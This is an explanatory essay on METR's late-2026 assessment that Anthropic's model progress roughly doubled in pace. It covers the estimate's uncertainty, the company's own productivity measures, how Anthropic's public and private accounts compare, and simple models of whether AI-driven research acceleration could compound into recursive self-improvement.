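From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of them concluded that it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

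### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

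The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could first use it, which put these models on the same timeline as the public ones. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After October 2025, scores on the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

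With the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer, unreleased models rule this out. Brinsa writes, more cautiously, that they made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

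AI mostly helped people do research and did little of it alone. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also heard of early signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's research therefore already met Ord's broad definition of RSI, but not Anthropic's own strict one.

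### How uncertain the estimate is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

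The index consists largely of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the same weakness, since they struggled to decide what to try after their first ideas failed. If people still have to make those decisions, a company could double its pace on graded tasks and still depend on people almost as much as before.

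METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effect. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a doubling, but they reported internal disagreement and would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

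Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

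METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because its staff were not simply confirming what they already believed. They had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a marked acceleration unlikely. But much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and another team with the same access might have reached a different number.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This was the most dramatic figure METR collected, and METR gave it little weight. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the programmers believed AI had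 made them 20% more productive, when it had made them about 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

Even if the polls were accurate, Anthropic would not be making progress 12 times as fast, because research depends on experiments as well as labour. In the standard formula for combining the two, if labour accounts for a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.9, getting 12 times as much labour from each researcher while running the same number of experiments raises research output only 2.1-fold.

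### The companies' own measures

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, but this share doesn't measure how much faster the company makes progress. If a model writes code that people could have written while they waited for a training run, its share rises but the next model arrives no sooner. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

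Another measure, closer to research itself, is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the result.

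Suppose this 26% is a share of the time people would have needed, and the work Claude leads now takes no time. If the other 74% took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR attributes a larger speed-up than this to AI. Most of that speed-up must then come from help with work that people still lead, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

OpenAI has set milestones instead of reporting a share. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to reach the next milestone, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

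The word "intern" implies more independence than OpenAI's own records show. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Agents that need help can still save a researcher a lot of time. But the milestone is about the kind of task a system can do, so a company could reach it without its research speeding up.

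### Whether Anthropic's account agrees with METR's

In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's higher figure of 1.9 came from adding newer unreleased models, according to Infobae.

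Part of the remaining difference comes from what each figure covers. METR's figure of 1.9 covers the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. So the pace could have roughly doubled without AI alone doubling it. The agreement is loose because the 80% is a guess. At the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, the same share would mean that AI alone made progress about 2.4 times as fast.

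The difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts is harder to dismiss. METR also read a private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, that version put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration at just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

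METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

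METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the report's staff survey was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it did so based on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which is roughly what METR then found in the autumn.

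These reviews complicate the charge that talk of self-improvement is marketing. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. A company trying to excite investors would probably exaggerate the acceleration, but METR thought Anthropic's public report had played it down. Anthropic may have had other reasons to understate it, such as to avoid admitting that it had crossed one of its own thresholds. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

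### A faster pace and a pace that keeps rising

Suppose that METR is right and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The pace could stay at its new level, or it could fall back, since a single boost to research wears off as ideas get harder to find. For AI to set off an intelligence explosion, earlier increases in pace would have to keep causing further ones.

Jones's equation can be used to calculate how quickly a boost wears off. Suppose that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, and that the exponents for duplicated effort (λ) and for ideas getting harder to find (β) are both 0.5. If AI suddenly quadruples research effort and then adds nothing more, progress is at first twice as fast as before the boost, then 1.4 times as fast after one year and 1.2 times after two. The table, in which the old pace is 1, compares this case with a level shift and with a pace that doubles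 every year.

| Pattern | Pace in October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Average in the first year | Average in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boost that wears off | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Level shift | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace doubles every year | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |

METR's results are consistent with all three. Each has a first-year average within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and an October 2026 value between 1.3 and 3, the range that would not have surprised METR's staff. One year of data can show that progress sped up without showing what will happen next.

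A level shift does not require a loop that could sustain itself. A loop gain of 0.5 permanently doubles the pace of progress if staff and compute keep growing as before. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace has settled there, the loop gain is about 0.4. Even a lasting tenfold acceleration would imply a loop gain of only 0.9. Evidence of an explosion would therefore have to come from a rise in the multiple of the old pace, not from any single value, however large.

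AI's share of the acceleration could grow while the pace stayed the same, so a growing share doesn't supply that evidence. For example, if hiring and other changes added 0.6 to the old pace of 1 in late 2025, and AI added 0.3, the pace would be 1.9. If the other changes added only 0.2 by October 2026, and AI added 0.7, the pace would still be 1.9, even though AI's contribution had more than doubled.

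The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, from another cause. Epoch AI's index showed a 90% acceleration in 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The record score then rose at a fairly steady rate, so the acceleration looks more like a one-time increase in pace from a new method than the start of a runaway process. Later improvements at Anthropic might follow the same course if they came from a few discoveries that a company can make only once.

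Combined figures can also mislead when companies grow at different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed. The faster revenue growth may still strengthen the loop, because it gives the companies more money for compute.

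The best reason to expect a further rise is that METR looked for serious limits on algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and found no evidence of them. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest view. A year without a bottleneck would also not show whether ideas were getting harder to find faster than AI was getting better at finding them.

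Mowshowitz draws a much stronger conclusion, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI possibly less than a year away and that he sees no clear bottleneck. He was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for some time. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

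Todd's extrapolation concerns who does the research, not how much each round of research yields, so it can't settle whether the gains would compound. The remaining work may also be harder to automate than the first quarter, particularly if it includes choosing research questions and judging ambiguous results. The trend still matters because people would no longer limit the pace if AI did take over that work.

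Brinsa is more sceptical about how much the evidence can support. He points out that setting up an experiment faster does not shorten the wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping. Lambert predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential, which is also compatible with METR's findings if the index now follows a steeper straight line. Naam's view is harder to reconcile with them, because he had seen no acceleration of this kind. But a loop gain of 0.4 would still leave the loop far from sustaining itself, as he expected.

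A second year of measurements would distinguish the three patterns much better than the first. If the pace doubled every year, progress from October 2026 to October 2027 would average four times the old rate, which is outside METR's present interval and far above the average of 2 for a level shift. A boost that wears off would average 1.3 times the old rate, and would be harder to tell from a level shift because the difference between their averages is smaller than the width of that interval. METR or another outside group would need to see the scores of unreleased models again, since these changed the estimate even within a few months.
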